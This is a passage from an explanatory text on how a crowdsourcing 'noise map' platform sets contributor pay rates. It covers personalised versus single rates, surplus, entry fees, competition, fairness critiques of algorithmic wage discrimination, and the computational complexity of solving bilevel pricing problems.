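This is the slope-weighted spread of the personalised rates. It grows with the square of the differences between them, so a platform whose contributors are similar gains little from separate rates. If the reservation rates were half as far apart, personalising would gain the platform only $3.71.

Personalising also requires accurate information. If the platform misjudged every reservation rate by $2, each personalised rate would be off by $1 and its profit would fall by $7, nearly half the gain from personalising.

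The platform can get most of the gain from personalised rates with only two rates. Suppose it pays one rate to contributors 1 and 2, say because both joined through a local campaign against noise, and another to contributor 3. Its best rates are $5.33 and $8, which earn it $81.33 and capture 82% of the gain from moving from a single rate to full personalisation. Grouping contributors 2 and 3 instead would earn $78.67, and grouping 1 and 3 only $71.20. The best groups put people with similar reservation rates together.

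### Who gains and who loses

Total surplus is the platform's profit plus the contributors' net gains from taking part. It is highest at r = p, where contributors keep working until the last hour costs them $10, which is what it is worth to the platform. At $10 an hour, the three record 44 hours and the surplus is $168, but the platform makes no profit.

| Scheme | Hours | Platform | Contributor 1 | Contributor 2 | Contributor 3 | Total surplus |
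|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for everyone | 44 | $0 | $72 | $64 | $32 | $168 |
| Single rate, $6.86 | 22 | $69.14 | $39.22 | $23.59 | $1.47 | $133.4 |
| Two tiers, $5.33 and $8 | 22 | $81.33 | $26.89 | $11.11 | $8 | $127.3 |
| Personalised, $4, $6 and $8 | 22 | $84 | $18 | $16 | $8 | $126 |

The single rate loses $34.6 of surplus because the platform holds down pay and therefore hours. Kline points out that a small raise above the employer's most profitable wage increases total surplus, since the employer's profit barely changes and every worker gains the full raise on the hours they already work. Raising the rate from $6.86 to $7.36 would cost the platform $1.75 and give the contributors $11.88.

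Personalised rates lose another $7.43, even though total hours stay the same, because the work is divided inefficiently. Contributor 1 stops when another hour would cost them $4, while contributor 3 continues until another hour would cost them $8. Moving a little of the work from contributor 3 to contributor 1 would produce the same recordings at a lower total cost to the contributors. In this model, as long as the same people are active, contributors lose $1.50 for every dollar the platform gains by personalising.

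Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers (2009), in *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature*, study the analogous problem of a seller that charges different prices in different markets. They credit Arthur Pigou with proving in 1920 that if demand curves are straight lines and the seller would serve every market at a single price, discrimination leaves output unchanged and lowers welfare. They also cite a general proof by Hal Varian that discrimination can raise welfare only if it raises total output.

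Personalised rates can raise total hours if a single rate would be too low for some contributors to take part. Suppose contributor 3 has a slope of 1 instead of 4. The best single rate is then $5.33, which is too low for contributor 3, and the surplus is $103.3. Personalised rates bring contributor 3 in at $8, which raises total hours from 14 to 16 and the surplus to $108. The total-surplus argument against personalised pay is therefore strongest when everyone would take part under a single rate.

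Hours can also change when contributors respond nonlinearly to pay. Aguirre and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how the curvature differs between markets, and that in some cases welfare rises and then falls as the permitted price difference grows. In such cases, limiting the gap between a platform's rates could produce more welfare than either a single rate or no limit.

### A rate of $10 plus an entry fee

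A per-unit rate determines both how much people work and how they share the gains with the platform. An entry fee lets the platform set these separately. The platform can pay the full $10 an hour, so that everybody works the efficient number of hours, and take its profit as a fixed weekly charge for using the app. Like any fixed payment, the fee affects only whether people join.

If the platform knows everyone's type, it can charge each contributor a fee equal to their whole gain, which is $72, $64 and $32. It then takes all $168 and leaves the contributors with no net gain. After the fee, contributor 1 earns $48 for 12 hours, or $4 an hour, and the other two average $6 and $8 an hour. These averages equal the personalised rates, but everyone works twice as long as they would under those rates.

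With a rate of $10 and a common fee of $30, all three contributors join and gain $42, $34 and $2, and the platform earns $90. The contributors and the platform all do better than at the single rate of $6.86. But the platform might charge more than $30, because its most profitable common fee at the $10 rate is $64, which earns it $128 and drives contributor 3 away.

Researchers tested a scheme of this kind with Uber drivers in Boston in 2016. Uber normally takes a percentage of each fare, whereas a taxi driver can pay a fixed charge to lease a medallion (a licence to drive a taxi) and keep the fares. According to *What drives drivers?* (2021), a research summary from the American Economic Association, the researchers randomly offered drivers an inexpensive virtual lease in place of the usual fee of 20 to 25%. Drivers who accepted worked considerably more, as the theory predicts. But many who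 drove long hours, and so would have gained from the lease, turned it down. Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, who ran the experiment, conclude in *Uber versus Taxi* (2021) that drivers gain considerably from being able to drive without a lease.

The researchers attribute the refusals to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A driver who takes a lease loses money if fares don't cover it, and New York taxi drivers complained of the stress of starting shifts "in the red". Caldwell also thinks that people value being able to drive for a couple of hours when it suits them, without owing anything in a bad week. On the noise map, contributor 3 would pay $30 for a net gain of $2, so one week when they were too busy to contribute could cancel the gains from many ordinary weeks.

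The platform could avoid the upfront payment by leaving the first three hours of each week unpaid and then paying $10 an hour. For anybody who records more than three hours, this is the same as a $30 fee. It would probably be no more popular, because a contributor who has to stop after two hours would earn nothing.

Fees also make the commitment problem worse. Once the platform has collected them, it would earn the most by cutting the rate back to $6.86, so contributors have to trust it not to.

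### What a rival platform changes

So far the contributors' only alternative has been not to record. Suppose a rival opens another noise map, an hour is also worth $10 to it, and the city is large enough for each platform to get X = 7r − 26 hours if both pay the same rate r. Suppose also that paying a dollar more than the other platform draws 7 hours away from it. An extra dollar then brings in 14 hours instead of 7, and neither platform wants to change its rate when both pay $7.90. If a dollar's difference moves 21 hours, that rate is $8.74. If contributors always switch to whichever platform pays more, the rate rises to $10 and the contributors get the entire surplus.

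Kline finds the same pattern in a job-search model in which workers take the best of several offers. When the value of a worker's output varies evenly across firms from zero to some maximum, a worker with one outside offer gets half the value of their output, and a worker with four gets 80%.

Having many employers does not guarantee competition, though. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) found that the elasticity of supply to a requester on Amazon Mechanical Turk was about 0.1, even though many requesters post small paid tasks on the website and switching between them seems easy. By the markdown rule, a requester could pay 9% of what a task is worth.

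Caldwell and colleagues describe mixed evidence on how strongly employers react to one another's pay. When US veterans' hospitals raised nurses' pay, nearby hospitals did too, but when large low-wage employers set their own minimum pay rates, other employers in the same markets did not respond.

When platforms compete, one can pay motivated contributors less only if they would lose that motivation by switching to a rival. If contributor 1 values any public noise map equally, the rival can profitably offer them more than $4, and competition removes the whole markdown, including the discount for enthusiasm. If they care about one particular map, perhaps because friends run it, the rival has to pay enough to make up for the intrinsic value they would lose by switching.

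Competing platforms may still personalise rewards or prices. Hu, Ma and Feng (2025), in *Reward Strategies on Competing Content Platforms*, model platforms that pay popular creators and consider whether to pay less valuable ones too. They find that a differentiated reward strategy is preferred when the platforms are similar and the less valuable creators bring in moderate returns. *From Centrality Discounts to Centrality Premia* (2026) models pricing by two platforms whose users influence one another. When users treat the platforms as close substitutes, personalised pricing gives discounts to the best-connected users, and consumers prefer it to a single price. However, in the model's approximate comparison, total welfare is at least as high under a single price.

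### Paying motivated people less

Under personalised rates, contributor 3 earns $8 for an hour of recording while contributor 1 earns $4 for an identical hour, because contributor 1 cares more about the result. Many people would find this unfair, even if both accepted their offers freely.

Legal scholars have raised a broader complaint about app-based work, where algorithmic pay-setting is already established, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026). Dubal's *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), which draws on several years of fieldwork with on-demand workers who were organising, argues that companies have extended price discrimination from consumers to workers, using detailed data to produce hourly pay that is personalised, variable and unpredictable. Teachout (2023) argues that such practices will increase economic and racial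 inequality and weaken solidarity among workers, and that they put workers in a humiliating position towards their boss. *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*, from the US research organisation Equitable Growth, argues for banning the practice, partly because a ban would give companies less reason to collect workers' data.

Some of this criticism does not apply to the model, because its personalised rates are posted in advance and stay fixed, so contributor 1 knows exactly what an hour will pay. A platform could answer the complaint about unpredictability in this way, but the complaint about unequal pay for the same work would remain.

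One reply is that pay is only part of what contributors get. Pay plus intrinsic value comes to $10 an hour for contributor 1 and $9 for each of the others. Caldwell and colleagues similarly note that an employer with wage-setting power does best to mark down the total value of a job, including its amenities. Contributor 1 also still gains more from taking part than contributor 3, $18 against $8.

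This reply is more convincing if the platform created the value. An employer that spends money on a pleasant office can reasonably count it as part of employees' compensation. But contributor 1 cared about traffic noise before the platform existed, and the platform uses that concern to pay them less.

The reply also assumes that a low reservation rate reflects enthusiasm. But someone who has no other way to earn money may have the same ρ_i as a committed campaigner, and the platform would offer both the same low rate under the formula. If reservation rates differ on average between men and women, personalised rates will too. Kline notes that the US Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for equal work, although the law was written for employees and many platforms treat contributors as independent contractors.

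A better argument for personalised pay is that it helps people who would not do the work unpaid. Contributor 3 gains $1.47 at the single rate and $8 at a personalised one. A platform that wants recordings from every district, including those with no campaigners, may have good reason to pay more where interest is low.

Even a platform that cares only about profit should take the complaint seriously, because unequal pay can change the quantities in the formula. Caldwell and colleagues cite a study of a national retailer where workers' decisions to quit depended strongly on how their pay compared with that of close coworkers, but only weakly on how it compared with the market. On the noise map, if learning about contributor 3's $8 rate lowered contributor 1's intrinsic value from $6 to about $3.20, the platform would lose the whole gain from personalising, even after adjusting contributor 1's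 rate.

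## Checking that an optimal reward exists and finding it

A single rate avoids the complaint about unequal pay but makes the platform's calculation harder. Under personalised rates, the profit from each contributor follows one parabola with one peak, whereas under a single rate, total profit switches to a new parabola each time another contributor joins. The platform therefore has to check that the whole curve has a highest point and that its formula gives that point.

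### When a best rate exists

A best rate exists because profit is continuous in the rate r, and a continuous function on an interval that includes both endpoints always reaches a maximum. Profit is (p − r)X(r), which is continuous because total hours X(r) rise with the rate without jumping. The platform only has to consider rates from $0 to p, since above p it loses money on every hour. If it can charge contributors, the interval starts at the lowest reservation rate, below which nobody works.

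This argument needs each contributor to have exactly one best response at each rate, which rising costs guarantee. Salas's *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives the general version, based on a theorem by Claude Berge. If payoffs are continuous and followers choose from a closed and bounded set of options that does not change abruptly with the leader's action, then as that action approaches some value, the followers' best responses can only approach a best response to that value. If there is only one best response to each action, it changes continuously with the action.

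The argument fails if the cost of an hour never rises. Suppose the platform has one contributor, who has 5 free hours a week, gets no intrinsic value from contributing and bears a cost of $4 for every hour. An hour is again worth $10 to the platform.

| Rate r | Best response | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $3.99 | 0 hours | $0 |
| $4 | anything from 0 to 5 hours | $0 to $30 |
| $4.01 | 5 hours | $29.95 |
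| $5 | 5 hours | $25 |

If the rate is above $4, the platform could gain by paying slightly less, so it would like to pay exactly $4. But at $4 the contributor breaks even on every hour and is indifferent between working 0 and 5 hours. The platform gets its $30 only if the contributor chooses to work 5.

An optimistic solution assumes that followers settle ties in the leader's favour, and a pessimistic solution assumes that they settle them against the leader. The optimistic solution here is a rate of $4, with 5 hours and a profit of $30. There is no pessimistic solution, because the leader earns nothing at $4, and for any rate above $4, a lower rate still above $4 earns more. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) calls these two solutions the strong and weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

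Salas proves that an optimistic solution exists under Berge's conditions if the leader chooses from a closed and bounded set and has a continuous payoff. For a pessimistic solution, the proof also requires every best reply at one rate to be close to some best reply at each nearby rate. The example fails this requirement because 3 hours is a best reply at $4, but the only best reply at $4.01 is 5 hours. Salas shows that pessimistic solutions exist when the whole problem is linear and the leader's decision does not appear in the follower's objective. Paying by the hour never meets the second condition, because the rate multiplies the contributor's hours in the contributor's payoff.

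With one rate and one kind of work, the difference is about a cent an hour. The platform can pay $4.01 and be sure of $29.95, and if it pays in whole cents, that is the pessimistic solution. Roch, Marcotte and Savard (2018), in *An approximation algorithm for Stackelberg network pricing*, note that a cautious road operator can do the same by slightly lowering the tolls on the route it wants drivers to take.

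The trick fails if the platform can't reward its preferred choice separately. Suppose the contributor could spend their 5 hours either recording sound, worth $10 an hour to the platform, or photographing junctions, worth $6. Both tasks cost the contributor $4 an hour, and the platform must pay the same rate for both. Raising the rate to $4.01 gets the contributor to work but leaves them indifferent between the tasks. The platform earns $29.95 if they record and $9.95 if they take photographs, and no change in the common rate removes that difference.

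Joining costs can also make the platform's best rate one at which a contributor is indifferent between joining and not joining. When Contributor 2 needed a $4 data plan, their hours jumped from 0 to 4 at a rate of $4. If an hour were worth only $5 to the platform, its best rate would be $4.

### Why profit can have several peaks

The slope of the profit curve is

(p − r)X′(r) − X(r)

Setting the slope of profit to zero gives the markdown rule. When contributor i joins at r = ρ_i, X′ rises by s_i but X does not jump, so the slope of profit jumps up by (p − ρ_i)s_i.

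On the noise map, contributor 2 joins at $2, where profit is already rising, and the slope of profit increases from 4 to 20. Contributor 3 joins at $6, where profit has begun to fall, and the slope changes from −4 to 12. Profit therefore rises to $65.33 at a rate of $5.33, falls to $64 at $6, and rises again to $69.14 at $6.86. A platform that started at $5 and moved its rate a few cents at a time, keeping every change that raised profit, would stop at $5.33 and forgo $3.81 a week. It would have to try a rate above $6.12 to find a higher profit.

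The outcome depends on how strongly contributor 3 responds to pay:

| Contributor 3's slope s_3 | Peaks in profit | Best rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | one | $5.33 |
| between 1 and 2.33 | two, the lower rate earning more | $5.33 |
| above 2.33 | two, the higher rate earning more | above $6.50 |

At s_3 = 7/3 (about 2.33), the platform earns the same profit, $65.33, at a rate of $5.33 or $6.50, so a best rate exists but is not unique. Contributors do better at $6.50, gaining $56.67 a week in total, compared with $38 at $5.33. Near this value of s_3, a small error in estimating one person's response slope can change everyone's pay by more than a dollar an hour while barely affecting the platform's profit.

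The single-rate formula can also give the wrong rate by including someone who would not work. Suppose contributor 3 has very little free time, so that b_3 = 2 and s_3 = 0.5. Applied to all three contributors, the formula gives ρ̄ = 5/3.5 ≈ $1.43 and a rate of $5.71. At that rate, contributor 3's hours are 0.5 × (5.71 − 6) = −0.14. They would actually record no hours, but including their high reservation rate raises the average. The correct rate is $5.33, based on contributors 1 and 2 alone. The mistake costs the platform only 43 cents a week, but the negative hours are a clear sign that the formula used the wrong active set.

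#### A condition that guarantees one peak

Profit has a single peak if the highest reservation rate is no higher than the midpoint between the lowest reservation rate and p:

ρ_max ≤ (p + ρ_min)/2

The profit from contributor i does not fall until the reward passes that contributor's personalised rate, (p + ρ_i)/2. If everybody has joined by the time the reward reaches the lowest of these rates, (p + ρ_min)/2, total profit rises until the last person joins and follows a single parabola afterwards. The formula for the full group then gives the optimal reward, whatever the slopes.

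Equivalently, the gap between the highest and lowest reservation rates must not exceed the gap between the highest rate and p. On the noise map those gaps are $8 and $4, so the condition fails. It would hold if contributor 3 started at $4 or less. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the version with b_3 = 2 violates it and still has one peak.

With thousands of contributors, the number of peaks in the profit curve depends more on the shape of the distribution of reservation rates than on its extremes. If reservation rates follow a bell curve or are evenly spread, and response slopes are unrelated to them, the smoothed profit curve has one peak. Kinks from individual contributors can add tiny peaks beside it, but missing these loses almost no profit. Two separate clusters of reservation rates, such as campaigners near $0 and hired recorders near $8, can produce two peaks far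 apart.

A wide spread of reservation rates also limits what any single rate can earn. In *Third-Degree Price Discrimination Versus Uniform Pricing*, Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub (2019) prove that a seller charging everyone one price earns at least half as much as it would by charging each group a separate price, if the profit from each group is a concave function of the price (it bends downwards throughout) and all groups have the same range of valuations. If either condition fails, one price can do arbitrarily badly. For the noise map, the same range would mean that everybody starts at the same reservation rate.

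Malueg and Snyder (2006), in *Bounding the relative profitability of price discrimination*, give a weaker guarantee that needs neither condition. With N groups, continuous demand and no economies of scale, separate prices earn at most N times the profit of a single price. When costs are constant, this holds because the seller can charge everyone the price that suits its most profitable group, and that group alone brings in at least the average profit per group under separate prices.

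They also show that straight-line demand can come arbitrarily close to the limit, and a similar example works for pay. Suppose three groups of contributors have reservation rates of $0, $9 and $9.90, and response slopes of 1, 100 and 10,000. With separate rates, each group is worth $25 a week, or $75 in total. With a single rate, the weekly total has three peaks: $25 at a rate of $5, $29.95 at $9.46, and $30.49 at about $9.95.

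### Finding the highest peak

Each peak belongs to one active set, and the active sets come in a fixed order, because a rate that attracts contributor 3 also attracts everyone with a lower reservation rate. With n contributors there are therefore only n sets to check. The platform can do so as follows:

1. Drop anybody whose reservation rate is p or more, and sort the rest from the lowest reservation rate to the highest.
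2. Go down the list, keeping two running totals: S, the sum of the slopes so far, and T, the sum of each slope times its reservation rate.
3. After adding each person, compute the candidate rate r = (p + T/S)/2.
4. Discard the candidate unless it lies between the reservation rate of the person just added and that of the next person on the list. For the last person, the upper limit is p.
5. For each remaining candidate, compute the profit, (pS − T)²/(4S), and choose the rate with the highest.

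| Active set | S | T | Candidate rate | Range in which the set is active | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | $4 | −$2 to $2 | discarded |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | $5.33 | $2 to $6 | $65.33 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 7 | 26 | $6.86 | $6 to $10 | $69.14 |

Profit can't peak at a reservation rate, because its slope only jumps up there, so the platform does not have to test those rates. If the platform can't charge contributors, it should also test a rate of $0 whenever a candidate rate is negative.

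Step 4 helps catch mistakes, but the platform could skip it when no candidate rate is negative. The formula never overstates profit at its own candidate rate, because a wrong set either leaves out people who would have worked or counts negative hours for people who would have done nothing. The highest profit in step 5 therefore always belongs to a consistent set.

Sorting takes O(n log n) time and the rest takes one pass through the list, so the whole procedure takes O(n log n) time. For a million contributors, that is roughly 20 million comparisons, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

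Similar procedures exist for sellers. *On Competing Wireless Service Providers* (2009) starts from a "fictitious price", the price that would be best if users could buy negative amounts. It then removes users whose purchases are negative and recalculates the price, repeating until no purchases are negative. In the noise map example, this kind of shortcut can stop too early. If s_3 = 2, the rate calculated for all three contributors is $6.40 and everyone's hours are positive, so the procedure would stop there with a profit of $64.80, even though a rate of $5.33 would yield $65.33.

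*Price Differentiation for Communication Networks* (2010) searches for the cutoff between the user groups that a network serves and those it does not. The search time grows with the number of groups, not the number of users. A platform can shorten its own search in the same way by pooling contributors of the same type and adding up their slopes. In *Third Degree Price Discrimination in Linear‐Demand Markets*, Kaftal and Pal (2008) give exact conditions for how many markets a single-price seller will serve. The conditions use the price at which each market's demand falls to zero and the area under its demand curve.

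The search stays manageable even if the platform can offer a few rates instead of one. With two tiers, the best split always puts contributors whose reservation rates fall below some cutoff in the lower tier and the rest in the upper one, so with n contributors there are only n − 1 splits to compare.

### Bilevel programs

The noise map example is a simple bilevel program, an optimisation problem that contains another one. The platform chooses the rate in the upper-level problem, and the contributors choose their hours in the lower-level problem. When choosing a rate, the platform can only assume hours that solve the lower-level problem at that rate.

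One standard way to solve such a program is to replace the lower-level problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy. For contributor i, either x_i = 0 and r ≤ ρ_i, or b_i x_i = r − ρ_i. With 30 contributors, these either/or conditions have more than a billion combinations. On the noise map, sorting by reservation rate cuts those to 30. A general bilevel program has no such ordering, so its solver may have to search a large share of the combinations.

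Computer scientists describe this difficulty using the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, a time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. We can turn the leader's optimisation problem into a yes-or-no question by asking whether the leader can reach a given target, such as a profit of $70.

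Bilevel programs are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, credit Robert Jeroslow with the first proof and Christoph Buchheim with showing more recently that the linear problem belongs to NP, which makes it NP-complete. Vicente and colleagues had already shown that it is NP-hard even to check whether a given solution is locally optimal, meaning that no nearby solution is better.

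#### One price can be enough

Sugishita and Carvalho prove that setting a single price between 0 and 1 is NP-complete if the follower solves a linear program, even when the price affects only one item in the follower's costs. So having only one rate does not by itself explain why the noise map is easy to solve.

In their proof, the follower chooses many linked variables, and its reply encodes the digits of the price in base three. As the price moves from 0 to 1, the reply runs through every combination of n yes-or-no answers. Finding the best price then amounts to finding a combination that satisfies a logical formula. The leader chooses only one price, but the number of peaks in its profit curve can grow exponentially with the size of the follower's problem.

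Each of the three contributors chooses one quantity and always increases it when pay rises, so their responses are simple. A single hourly rate could be hard to set if each contributor instead had to schedule linked tasks over a week, with travel times and deadlines.

Finding the optimum is easier when the follower's problem is small. Sugishita and Carvalho list several cases solvable in polynomial time, including linear bilevel programs with a fixed number of follower variables or constraints. They also give a polynomial-time method for finding a local optimum of a linear bilevel program with one bounded leader variable, although finding the global optimum remains NP-hard.

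#### Many rates and a choice of tasks

Suppose the platform pays different rates for recording in a park and at a station. An hour of recording is worth $6 to the platform in the park and $10 at the station. Anna can record at either place, and an hour costs her $2 in the park and $5 at the station. Ben can record only in the park, where an hour costs him $5.

Without Ben, the platform would pay Anna $5 an hour at the station and keep $5. To bring Ben in, it has to pay $5 an hour in the park, and it keeps only $1 an hour from his work. But Anna could now make $3 an hour after costs in the park, so the platform has to pay her $8 an hour to stay at the station. Its total falls from $5 an hour to $3, so it does better to leave Ben out.

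The platform can list the possibilities when there are two people, but with hundreds of people and tasks, each rate limits many others and the number of ways to match people to tasks is enormous. *Envy-Free Pricing in Large Markets* (2015) studies the equivalent problem for a shop that prices many items for buyers who each want one. Finding the prices with the highest revenue is NP-hard even if the shop never runs out of stock. Under certain assumptions about demand, the paper's algorithm guarantees at least 1/1.877, or about 53%, of the highest revenue.

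Road tolls are the best-studied problem of this kind. In the version introduced by Labbé, Marcotte and Savard, an operator sets tolls on some roads and drivers take the cheapest route. A toll road corresponds to a paid task, except that the driver pays the operator. Labbé and colleagues proved that a version with negative road costs and minimum tolls is NP-hard, and Roch and colleagues later proved that the problem remains NP-hard without minimum tolls.

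Roch and colleagues start from 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each clause lists three conditions on yes-or-no variables and the solver must satisfy at least one condition in every clause. They turn each clause into a small road network with three toll roads, one for each condition, and taking a road represents satisfying its condition. Toll-free shortcuts connect roads that represent contradictory conditions, such as "x is true" and "x is false", and a driver who can use a shortcut will not pay full tolls on the stretch it bypasses. The operator can therefore collect the maximum conceivable revenue only if some route avoids every contradiction, which means only if the puzzle has a solution.

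A fast algorithm can set tolls whose revenue is within a factor of ½ log₂ m + 1 of the best possible, where m is the number of toll roads. With 64 toll roads, that guarantees at least a quarter of the best revenue.

NP-hardness proofs like these would lose their force only if somebody found a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

#### Harder problems still

Some bilevel programs are probably beyond NP. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) shows that when both objectives are polynomials, even checking a leader's proposed answer may be hard, which puts the problem one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. The paper also shows that the leader's profit curve can have jumps even when both objectives are smooth. It concludes that general methods have to assume some regularity in the followers' problem. On the noise map,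 the contributors' rising costs provide that regularity.

The problem loses some of its regularity when tasks are all-or-nothing. *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) notes that linear bilevel programs appear to become harder when the variables can only be 0 or 1. With whole-number variables, the bilevel problem is still in NP if the number of lower-level variables is fixed.

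These are worst-case results, and particular problems can be much easier. The noise map problem is much easier because its contributors respond to a single rate and do not affect one another.

### Gradient methods

For large problems without a shortcut, the usual approach is to start from some set of rates and repeatedly move them along the gradient of profit, the direction in which profit rises fastest. For a single rate, the gradient is the slope (p − r)X′(r) − X(r).

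The difficult part is computing X′, the change in the followers' replies. For the noise map, it is the sum of the slopes s_i. If followers have many linked choices, computing it requires the second derivatives of all their payoffs and solving a large system of equations. First-order methods avoid this by using only first derivatives.

Many of them use a penalty. The platform pretends that it can choose the contributor's hours as well as the rate, but pays a price for choosing hours that the contributor would not. On the noise map, recording x hours instead of the best response costs contributor i

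(b_i/2)(x − s_i(r − ρ_i))²

The platform maximises its profit minus λ times this loss, where λ is a large number. For contributor 1 alone, the best rate is $4, while λ = 10 gives $3.68 and λ = 100 gives $3.97. With λ = 10, the platform plans on 6.32 hours, but contributor 1 would record only 5.68 at that rate. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/λ.

*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Niu, Wang and Ziani, 2025) extends this idea to several followers who may affect one another. It assumes that payoffs are smooth and that the followers' game has one stable equilibrium for each action of the leader. With k followers and a tolerance of ε, the method needs at most about k²/ε⁶ gradient evaluations, up to a constant factor and a slightly larger exponent. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the bound by about 64.

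The method is guaranteed to reach a point where each follower is within ε of their best payoff and the slope of the leader's objective is at most ε. Such a point is called stationary, and it need not be the best one. On the noise map, $5.33 and $6.86 are both stationary, so a gradient method that starts at $5 meets the guarantee even when it stops at the wrong peak, $5.33.

*Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2025) limits how fast such methods can be when there is one follower with a strongly convex problem and gradients are exact. It constructs an example on which every method in a broad class of first-order algorithms needs at least about κ^(3/2)/ε² steps to reach a stationary point to within a tolerance ε. The condition number κ measures how unevenly the follower's payoff curves. If the three contributors are treated as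 one follower, the largest curvature is 4 times the smallest.

Noise makes the limit much worse. Gu, Wu and Yang (2026), in *An Ω(κ_y⁸ε⁻⁶) Lower Bound for Stochastic NC-SC Bilevel Optimization with First-order Oracles*, prove that with noisy gradients the number of steps must grow at least as fast as κ⁸/ε⁶. The best existing methods already match the 1/ε⁶ part, so better algorithms of this type cannot improve on it. A platform that estimates gradients from fluctuating weekly hours would therefore need a very large number of steps to get a very precise answer, which is a good reason to use any structure the problem has.

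Contributors on the noise map also face a constraint, since they can't record negative hours. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) gives a method for problems with constrained followers. Under extra assumptions about curvature, the method needs about 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations to approximately satisfy the KKT conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum.

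The problem is harder when a follower can have several best replies. Two papers from September 2026 study lower-level problems that need not have a single peak. *Improved KKT Complexity for First-Order Bilevel Optimization under Weak Lower-Level Convexity* again looks for points that nearly satisfy the KKT conditions. *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* argues that a follower's reply should be tested for curvature as well as slope, because a payoff curve can be flat at a trough as well as at a peak.

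Wei and colleagues use a first-order method to set incentive payments. A leader adds side payments to the rewards of independent followers, each of whom plans a sequence of actions and may have several equally good plans. The method provably converges to a stationary point, under the optimistic assumption that followers break ties in the leader's favour. Wei and colleagues tested it in a small simulated grid world.

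Sugishita and Carvalho found that a published penalty method for linear bilevel programs fails on an example with two variables. The original problem has exactly one solution, but in the penalised version the leader can incur a fixed penalty once and then improve its objective without limit, however large the penalty is. The method works if the penalised problem is bounded, an assumption that the earlier proof omitted.

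A platform that relies on a gradient method can start it from many different rates and keep the best result. It can also compare that result with an upper limit on profit. On the noise map, no set of hourly rates can earn more than the $84 from fully personalised pay. If the search stopped at a rate of $5.33, the platform would know from this limit that it was earning at least 78% of the most that hourly rates could earn, but it wouldn't know that a better single rate lay $1.53 higher. For tolls, the equivalent limit is the cost of the cheapest route without toll roads minus the cost of the cheapest route when every toll is zero. Both limits are easy to calculate even when the best rates are hard to find.

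## When contributors' efforts affect one another

So far, each contributor on the noise map could choose their hours by looking at the reward alone. In many schemes, one person's hours change what another person's hours are worth. The contributors then play a game among themselves after the platform announces its reward, and the platform has to solve that game before it can choose the reward. Other people's effort makes a contributor worse off if everybody competes for the same money, and better off if a fuller map is more useful to the people who record for it.

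### Sharing a fixed pot

A platform with a fixed budget can announce a total sum R and divide it in proportion to effort. Yang, Xue and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing to Smartphones*, analyse this scheme for phone users who sell sensing time. If contributor i records x_i hours and all contributors together record X, contributor i's payoff is

u_i = R·x_i/X − k_i·x_i

The cost of an hour, k_i, is constant. The model leaves out intrinsic value, but k_i can stand for the reservation rate ρ_i as long as ρ_i is positive.

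Write Y_i for the hours that everybody else records, so that X = x_i + Y_i. The gain from working slightly more is

du_i/dx_i = R·Y_i/X² − k_i

This falls steadily as x_i rises, so the payoff has a single peak, at

x_i = √(R·Y_i/k_i) − Y_i

If k_i·Y_i is R or more, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the contributor stays out.

Competition can encourage or discourage a contributor. Suppose the pot is $100 and an hour costs the contributor $1. If the others record 4 hours in total, the contributor's best reply is 16 hours. The best reply rises to 25 hours if the others record 25, but drops back to 16 if they record 64 and falls to zero if they record 100.

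#### Who takes part

The equilibrium is easiest to find through the implied rate q = R/X, which is what an hour turns out to pay. Setting the gain from extra work to zero and rearranging gives each active contributor's share of the pot:

x_i/X = 1 − k_i/q

Anybody whose cost is q or more gets no share. When q equals the lowest cost, the shares add up to zero, and they grow steadily as q rises. Exactly one value of q therefore makes them add up to 1, so the equilibrium is unique. If m contributors are active and their costs add up to K, that value is

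q = K/(m − 1)

Suppose three contributors' hours cost them $1, $1.50 and $3. If only the two cheapest are active, the implied rate is 2.5/1 = $2.50 per hour, which is less than $3, so the third contributor stays out. The other two record 0.4R hours in total, split 0.24R and 0.16R, and get 60% and 40% of the pot. With a $100 pot, the $1 contributor records 24 hours and gets $60, and the $1.50 contributor records 16 hours and gets $40. The work costs each of them $24.

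Yang and colleagues find the active group by sorting people by cost, starting with the two who have the lowest costs, and adding the next person as long as that person's cost is below the pay rate implied by the current group. The group needs at least two members because a lone contributor would collect the whole reward for any amount of recording, and so could always do better by recording for less time.

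If the third contributor's cost were $2, they would join. The implied rate would fall to $2.25 and total hours would rise from 0.4R to 0.44R. The $1.50 contributor would work less and the $1 contributor slightly more.

The formula for q does not include the size of the pot, R. Doubling R doubles everybody's hours but leaves the implied rate at $2.50, so no pot is large enough to attract the contributor whose hour costs $3. A platform can attract that person by posting a rate above $3, but it gives up control over both the rate and the active set if it posts a pot instead.

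#### The best size for the pot

If every hour were worth $10, the platform would earn 10 × 0.4R − R = 3R and would want an unlimited pot. A best pot exists only if further hours become less valuable. Yang and colleagues assume that the platform's payoff is

λ·log(1 + Σ log(1 + x_i)) − R

The inner logarithm makes each additional hour from the same person less valuable, and the outer one does the same for each additional person. The constant λ sets how much the data is worth relative to money.

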